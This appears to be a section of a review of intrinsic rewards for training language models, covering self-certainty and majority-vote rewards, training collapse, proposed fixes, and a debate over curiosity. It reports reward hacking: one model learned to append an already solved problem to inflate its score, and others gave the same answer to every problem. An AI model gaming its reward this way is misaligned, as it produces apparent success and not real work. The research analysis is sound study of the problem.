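Rewarding a model for self-certainty, a measure of its confidence in its own output, worked nearly as well on mathematics as rewarding correct answers, and better on programming. A model half the size of the first improved from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Before training, it had answered chat-style questions with repetitive gibberish, so much of its gain probably came from learning to present what it already knew.

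Zhao and colleagues also tried scoring answers with a fixed copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current model scored its own answers. They concluded that a reward that changes with the model prevents such exploitation, but later experiments contradict that conclusion.

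### Agreement between samples

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded agreement instead of confidence. For each problem, the model writes 32 answers, and the most common final result stands in for the correct one:

$$r(y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \text{answer}(y) = y_{\text{majority}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an intrinsic reward on three sets of problems and tested it on other competition problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. When it was trained on the largest set, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while a model trained on correct answers continued to improve.

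As accuracy fell, agreement among the model's sampled answers rose suddenly. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that reasoned correctly and then gave 0 as its final answer. Shafayat and colleagues explain that giving the same answer to every problem is an optimal policy for this reward, since all the samples then agree.

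One recommendation is to stop training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find when performance peaks. This preserves the gains but brings back some of the outside checking that the method was meant to avoid.

### What happens when training continues

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) looked for settings that would prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards, four for confidence and one for agreement. Nearly every setting they tried eventually reduced accuracy. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

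Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, found the same pattern in programming. Two of them had worked on Intuitor. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6,753 problems, using each of four confidence rewards, and compared the results with those of a model that learned from test results. On LiveCodeBench, the model scored 16.6% after 30 updates with the best confidence reward, while the model that learned from test results scored 15.4% after 100. Scores with all four confidence rewards then levelled off or declined, and the score with self-certainty was down to 9.3% after 200 updates.

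Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the sharpest fall in accuracy in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, from a run of Intuitor on Qwen3-1.7B. Between updates 30 and 80, self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 and accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.43% to zero. In this run the current model scored its own answers, the arrangement that Zhao and colleagues had expected to be safe.

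Training on an intrinsic reward can do damage that persists after the reward is replaced. Jin and colleagues trained models on self-certainty, then gave them 40 updates based on test results. A model switched after 50 updates on self-certainty reached 15.1%, about the same as one trained on test results from the start, but a model switched after 105 updates reached only 12.0%. With another confidence reward, the late switch did much less harm, and the model recovered to 14.8%.

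Most of this evidence comes from models with eight billion parameters or fewer. Accuracy might rise for longer in larger models, but these experiments give no reason to expect it to rise indefinitely.

### Why the model grows surer without growing more correct

He and colleagues worked out what an agreement reward does to the probability *p* of the most common answer. If training found the best policy for the current reward, the new probability *p′* would satisfy

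$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where β is the weight of the penalty for changing the model. A real update goes only part of the way. Suppose each round doubles the odds. An answer that starts at 60% rises to 75%, 86%, 92% and 96%. If that answer is wrong, the right one falls from at most 40% to at most 4%. He and colleagues prove that *p* approaches 1 as long as the most common answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar result.

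Sampling more answers for a majority vote doesn't help if the model's most likely answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate that error from the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. For example, if a question has two possible answers and the model is right 40% of the time, a single sample is wrong 60% of the time, but a majority vote of 101 samples is wrong about 98% of the time.

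Early in training, many rewards are correct even when the majority answer is wrong, as *TRUER* (2026) describes. Suppose the right answer is 7, three of eight samples answer 5, and the rest each give a different wrong number. The three samples that answer 5 are wrongly rewarded, but the other five correctly receive nothing. Once all eight samples answer 5, every reward is wrong. This may be one reason the decline can be abrupt.

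To test whether training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether or not it was correct. Jin and colleagues found that self-certainty training raised confidence in both correct and incorrect programs, which made confidence a poorer guide to correctness. Zhao and colleagues had reported the opposite for mathematics, perhaps because their model had not yet collapsed.

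The reward formula affects how the model fails. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favours short answers. If each token has a probability of 90%, ten tokens have a joint probability of 35%, and a hundred have 0.003%. Averaging over tokens avoids this bias but can reward repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. He and colleagues suggest that averaging would probably prevent answers from shrinking. All four of Jin and colleagues' rewards were averages, yet their models' answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or fewer.

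### Small problem sets and attempted repairs

Whether training collapses can depend on the number of problems. He and colleagues rewarded agreement while training the same model for 600 updates on problem sets of different sizes. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and failed with 512 or more. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model's answers to those problems without altering its general behaviour much.

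In one test, the model trained on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was almost always wrong. Its accuracy on other problems still improved, so the gains can't have come from learning the right answers to the training problems. More likely, training made the model favor its preferred answers more strongly in general, which helps wherever those answers are correct.

The model's earlier training also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that rewards of this kind improved Qwen models on mathematics and science, but not Llama models. A Llama model did improve with these rewards after further training on mathematical text and worked examples of reasoning.

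Lu and colleagues tried to make the confidence signal harder to exploit. Their method sorts the tokens in each answer by self-certainty and compares answers at ten points in the ranking. One answer beats another if it is more confident at eight or more points, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of its rivals. The method excludes very short answers. In one comparison, its accuracy peaked at 73.4% and ended at 72.7%, while Intuitor's fell from 69.7% to 62.7%. This is an improvement, but some of the stability tests lasted only 80 updates, whereas the most stable run reported by He and colleagues took 1,000 updates to collapse.

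*Co-rewarding* also looks for agreement across rephrased versions of a question, and reports stable training where three simpler rewards collapsed. *TRUER*, from November 2026, points out that checking a model's answers against its own judgements will miss any mistake that both contain.

### Whether confidence counts as intrinsic motivation

Confidence and agreement are intrinsic rewards by Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion, because a program computes them the same way whatever the text means. But they have little in common with curiosity. One reward that He and colleagues tested is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, which equals the negative logarithm of perplexity. This reward is higher for more likely answers, whereas CDE rewards unlikely ones.

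In Oudeyer and Kaplan's typology, the closest match to a confidence reward is the reward for predicting perfectly, which would keep an agent in a dark room, where observations are easy to predict. But that reward depends on comparing predictions with observations. A language model's tokens are its own actions, so a confidence reward encourages it to act predictably. This is roughly the opposite of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' reward for varied actions.

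Rewards for confidence or self-agreement do not measure competence, since a model can be confident or give consistent answers without solving the problem. A confidence reward also grows as the model becomes more predictable, which pushes the model to become more predictable still. A reward for surprise usually shrinks as the agent learns, which makes a curious agent move on.

### Language models as judges for other agents

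A language model can also use its general knowledge to guide a different learner. Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in DoorKey, the grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal. After each step, a program describes in words what the agent sees. The language model Llama 3.2 then rates from 0 to 10 how much the new situation helps the agent reach its goal. The total reward is

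$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \beta_1\, r_{\text{novelty}} + \beta_2\, r_{\text{rating}}$$

where a separate network measures novelty. They ran the agent three times with novelty alone and three times with both extra rewards. With novelty alone, one agent usually scored above 0.6, one stayed near zero, and one reached 0.2 to 0.4. With the ratings added, one stayed below 0.2 and two reached 0.3 to 0.5. Quadros and colleagues conclude that the combination works significantly better, but three runs with such mixed results don't support that.

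The ratings measure usefulness, not interest, and they are extrinsic by Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion because they depend on what the agent sees. The program stores and reuses each rating, so the ratings don't fade and an agent could keep earning reward by looking at the key. Using the rating as a potential, as in Ng and colleagues' method, would remove that incentive.

In *Habitats*, a language model writes whole reward functions that it rates as interesting. AutoDiscovery, which Amayuelas and colleagues describe, comes closer to rewarding curiosity because its reward depends on what an experiment reveals. It compares a language model's degree of belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the change to guide the search for further hypotheses.

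### Sampling and investigation

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, published in November 2026, argues that researchers use the word "curiosity" too loosely. Its coauthors include Schmidhuber. When a language model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. Raising the randomness of its output, drawing many samples or searching through alternatives changes which outputs appear, but not how the model predicts. The paper sets five conditions for a curious agent:

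1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions that it expects to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have left its context window, the text that the model can take in at once.
5. It chooses for itself what to investigate.

The first four define curiosity about a given subject, and the fifth applies only to open-ended investigation. For example, an agent studying a new material would compare several hypotheses, run the experiment most likely to distinguish them, and use the result to choose the next experiment.

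The paper draws its evidence from published designs and reports no experiments of its own. CDE fails the first condition because its bonus concerns the model's own text. Voyager, an agent that builds a library of skills, has no component that scores its predictions. AlphaEvolve, which improves programs by repeatedly changing and testing them, works on problems that people set. WorldLLM meets the first four conditions. It keeps hypotheses in plain language, and tests and revises them without changing any weights.

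The definition is narrower than ordinary usage in reinforcement learning. Random Network Distillation, for instance, would fail the first condition because it predicts the output of a random network rather than the effects of actions. The fourth condition is debatable, since a person who can't form new long-term memories can still be curious.

A language model's predictions can also improve as it reads new observations, even though its weights stay fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions, but argue that it doesn't by itself make the model seek information or retain what it learned. They propose testing whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions that are equally valuable for its task. Until someone runs such tests, they say, curiosity in systems whose workings are hidden "has not been demonstrated". This is weaker than their main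 claim, that current agents only explore at random.

The strongest argument for varied sampling is that it works when the results can be checked reliably. A trained model's samples are much better than blind guesses, and a program can test thousands and keep the best. AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch made discoveries this way, and biological evolution produces new designs without predicting which mutations will be informative. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that varied proposals make a search more robust and help it escape dead ends.

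The disagreement therefore depends largely on how long a test takes. Suppose 16 hypotheses are equally likely and exactly one is true. Finding it takes about 8.4 experiments on average if an agent tests the hypotheses one at a time, but only four if each experiment rules out half of those remaining. This difference hardly matters when a test takes a second on a computer, but when it takes a week in a laboratory, an agent that chooses informative experiments saves about a month.
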